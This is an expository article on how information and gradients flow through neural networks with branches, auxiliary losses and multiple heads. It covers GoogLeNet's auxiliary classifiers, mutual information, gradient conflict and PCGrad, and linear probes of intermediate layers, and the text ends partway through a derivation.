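# Information flow and representation in networks with several output branches and auxiliary losses

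## Trunks, branches, heads and what information flow means

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes an output from an input in a series of steps called layers. In the simplest networks, the layers form a single chain. The first layer receives an input such as an image, each later layer works on the result of the one before it, and the last layer produces a prediction. Many other networks split into parallel paths that join again, have extra classifiers partway along, or end in several outputs with different purposes. In these networks, it is harder to tell where information travels, which training signals affect which layers, and how much we can learn about the rest of the network from a measurement at one point.

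### Layers and the two passes

The numbers that a layer puts out for a particular input are its activations. In an image network they usually form a grid, so that 28 × 28 × 192 means 28 by 28 positions with 192 values (channels) at each. A layer's representation is the same set of activations considered as a description of the input. Two photographs of huskies may differ in almost every pixel and still have similar representations late in the network. Write $h_0$ for the input, $h_k$ for the activations of layer $k$ and $w_k$ for its weights. The forward pass is then the calculation

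$$h_k = f_k(h_{k-1};\, w_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

from the first layer to the last.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss: a single number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer, or target. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the last layer's raw scores (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The backward pass computes the gradient of this loss, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The computation begins at the loss and applies the chain rule in reverse order,

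$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{k-1}} = \left(\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k},$$

and the training algorithm then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Activations carry information about the input forward. With the weights fixed, a photograph produces the same activations whatever its label. The label enters only at the loss, and from there gradients carry information about it backward. Suppose a network with three classes outputs the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second class is correct. For cross-entropy, the gradient at the logits is the prediction minus the one-hot label, here (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and its only negative entry marks the correct class. Earlier layers receive transformed versions of this gradient. When training ends, the backward flow stops and only its effect on the weights remains.

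The statement "information reaches layer 12" is therefore ambiguous without a direction. A programmer can keep only the forward direction with an operation called stop-gradient, which passes activations forward unchanged and blocks the gradient on the way back.

### Three structures

The standard example of branches that rejoin is the Inception module, the building block of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier presented in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). GoogLeNet's first module takes in a 28 × 28 grid with 192 channels and sends it down four paths. The first path applies 64 filters of size 1×1, where each filter computes one output channel from small patches of the grid. The second uses 1×1 filters to reduce the 192 channels to 96, then applies 128 filters of size 3×3. The third reduces the 192 channels to 16, then applies 32 filters of size 5×5. The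 fourth pools neighbouring values and projects the result to 32 channels. The module stacks the four results into 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels, and the next module takes all 256 as input.

What makes these paths branches is a temporary separation. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, define a branch as a sequence of layers without access, for a while, to parallel information that later layers still receive. On their count GoogLeNet has nine such four-way blocks. They also extend the idea to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its own input, $x \mapsto x + r(x)$. Two blocks in a row compute

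$$x + r_1(x) + r_2\big(x + r_1(x)\big),$$

a sum in which $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand side by side like branches. The likeness is only partial, since the input of $r_2$ includes the output of $r_1$.

GoogLeNet also has classifiers along its depth. Szegedy and his co-workers attached two of them, to the third and sixth of the nine modules, mainly in the hope of strengthening the gradient in the middle of the network. Each is a small network in its own right, with a pooling layer, a 1×1 convolution, a layer of 1,024 units and a softmax over the same 1,000 classes as the main output. Training minimized

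$$L = L_{\text{main}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{third}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{sixth}},$$

and the designers discarded both extra classifiers afterwards. The first term is the main loss and the other two are auxiliary losses.

In the remaining structure, several heads share one trunk. A network for a car's camera might have one head that marks the lanes and another that estimates distances, both fed by the same stack of layers. A language model might have one head that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) and a second that predicts the token after that. Each head has its own loss, and the gradients from the heads add up where the heads meet the trunk.

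Which layers count as trunk depends on the outputs under discussion. In GoogLeNet, all three outputs share the layers up to and including the third module, two share the fourth through sixth modules, and the layers after the sixth feed only the main output.

### One classifier, several names

Take the activations $h_k$ of any intermediate layer and attach a classifier to them, in the simplest case a linear one:

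$$f_k(h_k) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b).$$

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses this form, where $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's own weights. The name for such a classifier depends on whether its gradient reaches the trunk and whether its output is used at inference.

| Gradient reaches the trunk | Answer used at run time | Name |
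|---|---|---|
| no | no | probe |
| yes | no | auxiliary classifier |
| yes | yes | exit, trained together with the trunk |
| no | yes | exit, added to a finished trunk |

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. They place a stop-gradient between each probe and the network, and draw it in diagrams as a diode, which lets current through in only one direction. Removing the stop-gradient turns a probe into an auxiliary classifier, so training the probe also changes the layer it measures.

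An auxiliary classifier can become an exit without any change to its weights if users keep it after training and act on its predictions. Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, has an auxiliary branch that users can discard after training, but Alain and Bengio remark that they don't have to.

### Mutual information, and why it cannot grow

"Information" has an exact meaning in Shannon's theory. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about a quantity $Y$, measured in bits; a fair coin has one bit. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ lowers that uncertainty on average:

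$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

If half the photographs in a collection show a lion, the label "lion or no lion" has one bit of entropy. If a guess based on some layer's activations is right nine times out of ten, whether the guess is "lion" or "no lion", about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The layer therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the label.

The data processing inequality puts a limit on this quantity. Suppose $T$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, which one writes as a chain $Y \to X \to T$. The information that $X$ and $T$ jointly hold about $Y$ splits up in two ways,

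$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;T \mid X) \;=\; I(Y;T) + I(Y;X \mid T).$$

The second term on the left is zero because $T$ adds nothing about $Y$ once $X$ is known, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence $I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y)$, which means that processing $X$ cannot increase the information it carries about $Y$. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) point out in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that the layers of an ordinary network form such a chain, so information about the label cannot increase from one layer to the next.

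The number of activations in a layer does not measure how much information the layer carries. GoogLeNet takes in an image of 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528 numbers, and its first layer outputs 112 × 112 × 64, or 802,816. The output has more than five times as many numbers as the input but contains no additional information about the image. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) treats dimensionality as only a rough estimate of information content because it ignores correlations between the numbers.

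In a network with branches, the inequality applies to a cut. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) defines a cut by dividing the nodes into two groups, with the inputs in one and the outputs in the other. The cut consists of every connection from the input group to the output group. The nodes in the output group depend on the input only through those connections taken together, so the chain holds and the inequality follows.

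A single branch is not a cut, as an example from Venkatesh and colleagues shows. Let $M$ and $Z$ be the results of two independent fair coin flips. One path carries $M \oplus Z$, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree, and the other carries $Z$. Each path alone has zero mutual information with $M$, but the node where they meet combines them and recovers $M$. Someone who measured only one path would conclude that the message had disappeared and then reappeared, although the two paths together held the full bit throughout.

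The inequality still applies within each branch, so nothing that leaves a branch can carry more information about $M$ than what entered it. But one branch holding little information doesn't imply that the layers after the junction hold little. Adding up separate measurements of the branches overestimates the total when two branches carry copies of the same bit. Venkatesh and colleagues note that information flow, as they define it, is not conserved the way water in pipes is. In their definition, information about $M$ flows on a connection if that connection depends on $M$ given some subset of the other connections, possibly the empty one. They have to try every subset because conditioning on all the other connections at once gives zero whenever one of them carries a copy of the signal.

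In the structures above, the stacked output of an Inception module and the sum after a residual block are full cuts, but the correction $r(x)$ inside the block is not. If no head has a connection that bypasses the last layer of a trunk, that layer is a cut between the input and all the heads, so no head can recover information about the input that the layer has lost.

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) treats each whole layer as a single variable, which respects the chain, and estimates its mutual information with the input and the labels by sorting each activation into one of 30 bins. But *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, the true mutual information between input and layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs,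 it is a constant that does not depend on the weights. The 2017 experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the constant is 12 bits at every hidden layer, both before and after training. The changes in the binned estimates therefore came from the binning. Networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, behave somewhat differently, though *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) lists other difficulties with them.

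### Less information, easier to use

Additional layers can only lose information about the label, but they are useful because they can make the remaining information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump, the bytes of an image file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The hex dump contains more information, but a person on the savannah could use only the photograph quickly enough to escape. For the same reason, a linear classifier can do better on a deep layer than on the pixels, and Alain and Bengio's probes improved with depth almost without exception.

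A network small enough to check by hand shows both effects at once. Let the input be two fair coin flips, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and let the label be whether they differ. The input has two bits of entropy and determines the label fully. A linear classifier on $a$ and $b$ nevertheless gains nothing: the lowest cross-entropy it can reach comes from answering "50 per cent" every time. Now insert a layer of two ReLU units,

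$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a).$$

Both units are zero when the flips agree, and one unit is 1 when they differ, so a linear classifier can recover the label by testing whether $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds one half. The layer has 1.5 bits of entropy, compared with two in the input, because it does not preserve whether two agreeing flips were both 0 or both 1. It keeps the full bit of information about the label and makes the two classes linearly separable.

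Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this notion of usefulness into a quantity. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear classifiers, and define $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ as the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach with $X$ as input. Usable information is the improvement over predicting without any input:

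$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

With no restriction on the predictors, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With linear predictors, the coin-flip layer raises it from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything about the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They present the result as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better: a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, and the quantity that grew is a different one.

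Limited training data gives a second reason why discarding information can help. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in $d$ dimensions, and a classifier that estimates each centre from $N$ labelled examples and picks the nearer one. With $S$ for the squared distance of a centre from the origin divided by the variance of the scatter, the error rate is approximately

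$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2} + 1}}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. A projection down to $k$ dimensions that keeps the line between the centres leaves $S$ alone and replaces $d$ by $k$, which lowers the error for every finite $N$. With $S = 4$ and ten examples per class, going from 1,000 dimensions to 100 takes the error from about 30 per cent to about 10. The ideal classifier, which knows the true centres, errs 2.3 per cent of the time and gains nothing from the projection. The theorem covers only this simple model, though the two authors report matching trends for deep image classifiers.

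All of this is relative to one label. Suppose the two ReLU units above are the end of a trunk, and a second head has to report $a$ itself. When the flips differ, the head can tell from the units which of the two was 1. When they agree, the information about $a$ is lost, so no head on that trunk, however large or well trained, can be right more than three quarters of the time.

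## How several losses act on the layers they share

Whether a trunk keeps the information that a second head needs depends on the losses that trained it. A network with several outputs usually trains on a single number, the main loss plus a weighted sum of the auxiliary losses:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \sum_j w_j L_j .$$

The designer picks each weight $w_j$, such as the 0.3 in front of GoogLeNet's two extra classifiers.

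### The summed gradient

Let $h$ be the activations at the point where the heads leave the trunk. A small change in $h$ changes every head's loss at once, and the changes add up, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial h} + \sum_j w_j \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h}.$$

Each term on the right comes from one head. Below $h$, the backward pass multiplies the sum of these terms by one matrix after another. Because this multiplication is linear, a single backward pass through the trunk is enough for any number of heads. A head's weights receive only the gradient of that head's loss, scaled by its $w_j$.

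An auxiliary loss's influence depends on the length of its gradient as well as its weight. If its gradient at $h$ is ten times as long as the main one, a weight of 0.3 still leaves it three times as long. The balance also depends on whether the trunk was trained alone first. Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) measured this for networks with exits in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*

When classifiers sit at different depths, their losses reach different layers. Mokssit, Karrakchou and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Gated Training for Efficient Early-Exit Neural Networks*, describe a trunk of consecutive blocks with an exit after each. The loss of exit $e$ depends only on blocks 1 to $e$, so the weights $\theta_k$ of block $k$ receive

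$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{e \ge k} \lambda_e \frac{\partial L_e}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $\lambda_e$ is the weight on exit $e$. The same rule gives the following for GoogLeNet.

| Modules | Losses whose gradients arrive |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | main, 0.3 × third, 0.3 × sixth |
| 4 to 6 | main, 0.3 × sixth |
| 7 to 9 | main |

### What stop-gradient changes

*FineART* (2026) explains that the backward pass treats the output of a stop-gradient as a constant. If an auxiliary head reads $h$ through a stop-gradient, its loss contributes nothing to the summed gradient at $h$ but still trains the head's own weights. This differs from freezing the trunk, because the trunk keeps learning from the other losses. The stop-gradient doesn't change the forward pass, so networks with and without it come to differ only because training updates their trunks differently.

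An, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Wiring Matters* how large that difference can be. In their network, a pretrained vision-language model processes camera images and an instruction, and an action head turns its activations into movements of a simulated robot arm. They added an auxiliary head that predicts where the gripper will next make contact. The robot completed 93.1 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark without the auxiliary head, 85.5 per cent when the head's gradient flowed into the trunk, and 96.2 per cent when a stop-gradient blocked it. The last result also depended on a learned connection that fed one of the auxiliary head's intermediate features into the action head. When that connection started at zero instead of at random values, the result was 2.7 points lower, close to the level without the auxiliary head. So the stop-gradient removed the harm, but most of the gain above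 that level came from the connection.

In that experiment, the main loss still trained the trunk. Some robot models instead place the stop-gradient in front of the action head, which prevents the main loss from training the trunk. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that a new head starts with random weights, so the gradients it sends back can disturb a pretrained trunk. According to the paper, the restriction is sensible if and only if the trunk also learns to predict actions directly, as part of its language output.

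Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, tested this condition on a driving model. They switched two things on and off independently: the gradient from the action head into the trunk, and an auxiliary loss that trains the trunk to predict the same future trajectory as discrete tokens. In open-loop tests, which compare predicted trajectories with recorded ones, blocking the gradient raised the error only slightly when the token loss was on. Without the token loss, letting the gradient through cut the error by about a quarter. Both results fit the condition. But in closed-loop tests, where the model drives in a simulator and its earlier decisions affect the situations it meets later, letting the gradient through increased progress along the route by about 17 per cent with the token loss and by 40 per cent without it. A substitute loss on the trunk seems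 to replace only part of what the trunk learns from the main loss.

### Gradient conflict

Blocking a loss entirely is a drastic measure, and it makes sense only if the loss does harm. The usual diagnostic compares directions. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of two losses with respect to the shared weights. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\, \lVert g_2 \rVert},$$

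and Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call the gradients conflicting when it is negative. A small step of size $\eta$ against the sum $g_1 + g_2$ lowers the first loss by about $\eta\, g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$. Take a trunk with two weights and

$$g_1 = (1, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-0.6,\, 0.8).$$

Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), and its dot product with $g_1$ is 0.4. The first loss therefore falls at 0.4 times the rate it would alone, and the same calculation gives the same result for the second.

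The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which matter at least as much. If $g_2$ were three times as long, (−1.8, 2.4), the cosine would still be −0.6, but the sum would be (−0.8, 2.4). Its dot product with $g_1$ would be −0.8, so a small step against the summed gradient would now raise the first loss.

Conflicting gradients do not always cause problems, since a small enough step against the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. Yu and colleagues expect damage when the conflicting gradients also have very unequal lengths and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. The step then improves the dominant loss less, and harms the other more, than one would calculate from the initial gradients. Training that successfully reaches a compromise between losses also ends in conflict. At a minimum of the total loss the summed gradient is zero,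 so with two losses their weighted gradients must be equal and opposite, with a cosine of −1, unless both are zero.

Measured cosines between task gradients therefore need careful interpretation. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a negative ratio of 53.8 per cent between its main task and auxiliary clinical tasks, and presents this as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict. If the ratio is a share of training steps, it is weak evidence, because two unrelated, noisy gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), joint training hurt performance although the cosine between two of the tasks was −0.0002. The paper attributes the harm to that slightly negative value, but gradients so close to perpendicular hardly affect each other's losses in a small step, so the cause probably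 lies elsewhere. When the gradients come from different inputs, the cosine also partly reflects the difference between the two sets of data. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that cosines predicted well which tasks help each other when both gradients came from the same molecules, and that the prediction got steadily worse as the overlap shrank.

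### Weighting, rescaling and projection

The simplest remedy is to lower the weight of the auxiliary loss. In the example with the long $g_2$, a weight of one third restores the sum to (0.4, 0.8). The gradients still conflict, since a positive weight doesn't change the cosine between them, and the trunk suits the auxiliary head less well. Some methods adjust the weights during training. According to *CRLoMTL* (2026), GradNorm sets them by how fast each task is learning, and Dynamic Weight Average by how much each loss has recently changed. The choice of rule may not matter much, because, as *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) notes, weights drawn at random at every step can work surprisingly well.

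A fixed loss weight also imposes the same compromise on every training example. Mokssit and colleagues vary the weight by example, so that a deeper exit receives a gradient from an example only if every earlier exit classified it wrongly or with low confidence. This protects the early exits but leaves the last one with too few examples, and its loss stalled near 0.80 while the other two reached about 0.62 to 0.65. A gradual version of the rule lowered the last exit's loss to about 0.60 to 0.62, but the first exit's loss rose to about 0.68 to 0.70.

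Gradient rescaling changes the gradients that reach the shared trunk and leaves the losses unchanged. A designer can multiply a head's gradient by a constant where it enters the trunk, while the head itself still trains at full strength. A constant of zero is a stop-gradient. Other methods compute each task's gradient separately and rescale them all to similar lengths. This prevents a long gradient from dominating, but the update no longer follows the gradient of any fixed total loss. It also amplifies the gradient of a task that is almost solved, which is short because little error remains.

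Projection changes the directions. The method of Yu and colleagues, PCGrad, checks each pair of gradients and, where they conflict, removes from each the component that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2 .$$

For the two vectors of length 1, this gives $g_1' = (0.64, 0.48)$ and $g_2' = (0, 0.8)$, which sum to (0.64, 1.28). Both losses now fall at a rate of 0.64 instead of 0.4. But the new sum is 1.6 times the plain sum (0.4, 0.8), so a larger learning rate would have done the same. This is true of any two conflicting gradients of equal length, so projection changes the direction of the step only when the lengths differ. With the long $g_2$, the projected sum is (0.64, 2.88), and the first loss falls at 0.64, whereas the plain sum made it rise. The second loss falls more slowly, at 5.76 instead of 7.2.

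Projection and most rescaling methods need a separate gradient for every task, so their time and memory use grows with the number of tasks. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared several such methods with the plain sum of losses on image classification, including a benchmark with 40 tasks, and on reinforcement learning. They trained the plain sum with standard single-task regularization and stabilization techniques, and no specialized method beat it consistently. Yu and colleagues had reported large gains for PCGrad, above 30 percentage points in one reinforcement learning setting. Kurin and colleagues suspect that weak regularization and variation between runs made the plain sum look worse than it was, and they suggest that the specialized methods work partly as regularizers. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts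 via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) also warns that such methods can even harm performance. The plain weighted sum is the sensible default unless measurements on the network in question show otherwise.

### A trunk with one unit

A model small enough to solve exactly shows where a conflict comes from. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The trunk has a single linear unit,

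$$h = a\cos t + b\sin t,$$

and training can change only the angle $t$. The auxiliary head has to report $a$ and the main head has to report $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Each head multiplies $h$ by one number.

Since $h$ and both targets have variance 1, the best multiplier for a target $y$ is its correlation with $h$, and the remaining squared error is one minus the square of that correlation. The correlation of $h$ with $a$ is $\cos t$, and with the main target it is $(\cos t + \sin t)/\sqrt{2}$. Hence

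$$E_{\text{aux}} = \sin^2 t, \qquad E_{\text{main}} = \frac{1 - \sin 2t}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative of $E_{\text{main}} + w E_{\text{aux}}$ to zero gives $-\cos 2t + w \sin 2t = 0$, or

$$\tan 2t = \frac{1}{w}.$$

| Auxiliary weight $w$ | Angle $t$ | Main error | Auxiliary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 36.7° | 0.021 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 22.5° | 0.146 | 0.146 |

The row for $w = 0$ also gives the result of a stop-gradient, where the main loss alone trains the trunk and the auxiliary head fits its target as well as it can from the trunk's output. For small $w$, the auxiliary error falls by about $w/2$, while the main error rises by only about $w^2/4$ because it is flat around its minimum. At $w = 0.1$, the auxiliary error falls by about 0.05 and the main error rises by about 0.0025.

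The two gradients conflict only for some values of $t$. If $t$ starts at 80°, both losses push it down, and the cosine between their gradients is +1 until $t$ reaches 45°. After that, the losses push $t$ in opposite directions, so gradients that agree early in training may conflict later.

PCGrad does badly in this model. Between 0° and 45° the gradients are exactly opposed, so projection removes both and the trunk stops moving. It stops at about 45° when it starts from 80°, with a main error of 0, but at about 0° when it starts from −20°, with a main error of 0.5. Minimizing the plain sum of the losses leads to the same compromise from either side. Yu and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the total loss or a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. They argue that noise in real training makes exact opposition unlikely, but this model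 has only one angle to adjust, so conflicting gradients are always exactly opposed.

With a second unit, the trunk can pass on $a$ and $b$ separately, so each head can form its own combination and both errors are 0 for every $w$. The targets are the same, so the harm came from the trunk's limited capacity.

In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) prove that if the trunk of a linear network has at least as many units as there are tasks, some optimum gives every head the solution it would reach if trained alone. The tasks then don't interfere with each other, but a task with little data also gains nothing from the others. They therefore recommend a trunk somewhat too small to allow this. On six text classification tasks, their shared network did best with 100 units, against 1,205 for the six separate networks combined. Average accuracy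 rose from 82.6 to 85.1 per cent, although accuracy at recognizing question types fell from 85.7 to 78.7 per cent.

The less the tasks overlap, the more they compete for a small trunk. According to *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), correlated tasks can reuse the same bits of information, while weakly related ones need more shared capacity or private routes. In the one-unit model, changing the auxiliary target to $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which is uncorrelated with the main one, removes the gradual compromise. The unit fits the main target exactly for every $w$ below 1 and the auxiliary target exactly for every $w$ above 1. With more tasks, no choice of weights can reach some compromises. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) gives an example with three tasks on one linear unit, where no weights produce the balanced solution. When the network is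 wide enough, the trade-off disappears and any weights work.

### Weak heads and strong heads

An auxiliary classifier can compete with the main output, even though the two often predict the same label and trunks in practice have hundreds or thousands of units. This is because a head can use label information only in a form it can decode, and a weak head can decode fewer forms.

Xu and colleagues write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ for the lowest loss that a head from a family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach. Enlarging the family cannot raise this loss, so a larger head does at least as well on every possible trunk. More trunks also bring it close to its best result, so the main loss can be minimized over a larger set of them. A head with no restrictions would need the trunk only to preserve the information about the label, and rearranging that information would not help it.

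Suppose the auxiliary label is whether the two coin flips of the previous section, $a$ and $b$, differ, the main target is $a$ itself, and the trunk is one layer of two ReLU units. If both heads are linear, no setting of the two units lets both heads predict their targets without error, because units that make the auxiliary label linearly readable can't also keep $a$ linearly readable. Adding a third unit to the trunk would solve the problem, and so would giving the auxiliary head two hidden ReLU units of its own. With the larger head, the trunk passes on $a$ and $b$ unchanged, the main head reads $a$, and the auxiliary head computes $\max(0, a-b) + \max(0, b-a)$ using weights that the designer can discard after training.

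A head that can solve its task alone has little effect on the trunk, so it is a poor choice if the designer added the loss to shape the trunk's early layers. Strong heads also require more computation.

*Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared auxiliary classifiers of different strength on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier made of residual blocks. Adding two classifiers that each had only a pooling layer and one fully connected layer lowered the accuracy of the main output by 1.17 percentage points. Two classifiers built from residual blocks raised it by 0.60 points, but training took almost twice as long as without them. On a smaller network and data set, the error was 29.97 per cent without auxiliary classifiers, 31.85 per cent with the simplest ones and 30.24 per cent when those had one added convolution. A shallow stack of residual blocks reduced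 the error to 29.39 per cent, but a deeper stack reduced it only to 29.89 per cent. The comparison does not isolate strength, because the larger classifiers also shrink the image grid in learned stages, while the simple ones pool it in a single step. The best size also depends on whether the trunk trains along with the classifiers, as Kubaty and colleagues found for exits.

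## Probing: what a separate classifier can read from each layer

A probe's gradient never reaches the trunk, so its error on held-out examples can measure how well one kind of classifier predicts a label from a single layer's activations.

### The procedure

For a finished network, Alain and Bengio proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run labelled images through the network and save the activations $h_k$ of every layer of interest.
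3. For each layer, fit a separate classifier $\operatorname{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$ to the labels by minimizing the cross-entropy.
4. Measure each classifier's error on images that played no part in the fit, and compare the errors by depth.

Storing the activations on disk saves time because fitting the probes takes many passes over the data. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the researchers could run about 100 images a second through the network but could read saved activations for 6,000 a second from disk. To follow a network during training, one can instead attach the probes with stop-gradients and train them alongside it.

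The fit in step 3 is a convex problem. For one example with label $y$, the loss is

$$\log \sum_c e^{s_c} - s_y, \qquad s = W h_k + b,$$

where $s_c$ is the score of class $c$. The first term is a convex function of the scores and the second is linear. Because the network is frozen, $h_k$ is a constant and the scores are linear in $W$ and $b$. The loss is therefore convex in $W$ and $b$, and so is its average over all examples, which means that every local minimum is a global one. If one layer's probe ends with a higher training loss than another's, the cause lies in the activations and not in an unlucky starting point. A probe with a hidden layer of its own loses this guarantee, which is one reason why Alain and Bengio held back from multi-layer probes.

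A linear probe on a large layer can be too big to be practical. One layer of Inception v3 has 426,320 activations, so with 1,000 classes, a probe on all of them needs about 426 million weights. These take up 1.7 gigabytes, more than the whole network. A probe that large can also memorize its training examples. One way to shrink it is to keep a fixed random subset of the activations. Another is to average each channel over all grid positions, leaving one number per channel. A learned projection to fewer dimensions would also shrink the probe, but the projection matrix may need more storage than the original probe.

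### From handwritten digits to Inception v3

Alain and Bengio first tried their probes on a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They placed a probe before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. When the weights were still random, the probes' error fell from 8 per cent at the start of the network to 2 per cent further on, and the first ReLU contributed most to this drop. After training, the error fell at every step with one small exception.

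As the result for the untrained network illustrates, a layer of random ReLU units can make classes easier to separate, for the same reason that the two units in the coin-flip example did. A low probe error therefore doesn't show that training made the classes easier to separate, and an untrained copy of the network is a necessary baseline.

The ResNet-50 experiment used a network already trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each probe read the output of one of the network's 16 residual blocks, after every channel was averaged over the grid.

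| Residual sums | Channels | Probe error, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The probe error falls at almost every step from the first layer to the last, although the training loss acts directly only on the last layer. The last probes have eight times as many features as the first, which may explain part of the drop. The largest single improvement, from 0.51 to 0.41, comes where the number of channels doubles from 1,024 to 2,048. But extra features can't explain the whole drop, because the error also falls from each block to the next within every group of blocks, where the number of channels is constant. The error also rises slightly where the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024.

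Alain and Bengio also tested whether the auxiliary branch of Inception v3 "leads training", meaning that its classifier has a lower error than the main head early on. They measured the network at four points over two weeks of training. The auxiliary head had a slightly lower error, but they caution that this may not hold at the end of training. This difference is also weak evidence on whether the branch helps the trunk, because testing that requires a comparison with a network trained without the branch.

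These probes used 1,000 random activations per layer, which favours small layers. The sample covers a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations, but only about one in 426 activations in the layer with 426,320. If ten particular activations in each layer reveal the class, the sample from the small layer contains 2.5 of them on average, and the sample from the large layer contains 0.02. The loss is milder in practice because neighbouring positions in a grid carry similar values. Of the 17 layers with probes, 13 had more than 100,000 activations, so most of the comparisons are roughly fair. But image networks usually shrink the grid with depth, so deep layers still look more separable partly because the sample covers a larger share of them.

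Repeated probing can also show changes that aren't visible in a single error rate. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, fitted probes at many points during very long training runs and mapped the regions of input space that each probe assigned to each class. In the deeper layers, these regions tended to break into smaller pieces while the network memorized unusual examples, then stopped fragmenting further once the network fitted the training set perfectly.

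### What the probe's loss estimates

Fitting a probe means searching a family $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers for the member with the lowest cross-entropy, so a probe gives an estimate of usable information as Xu and colleagues define it. With $N$ examples, the estimate is

$$\hat I_{\mathcal{V}} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{1}{f[\varnothing](y_i)} \;-\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{1}{f[h_i](y_i)},$$

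where $f[\varnothing]$ is a prediction made without seeing any activations and $f[h_i]$ is one made with them. For a classifier, the best prediction without activations is simply the frequency of each label.

Xu and colleagues also prove how far the estimate can be off. If every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

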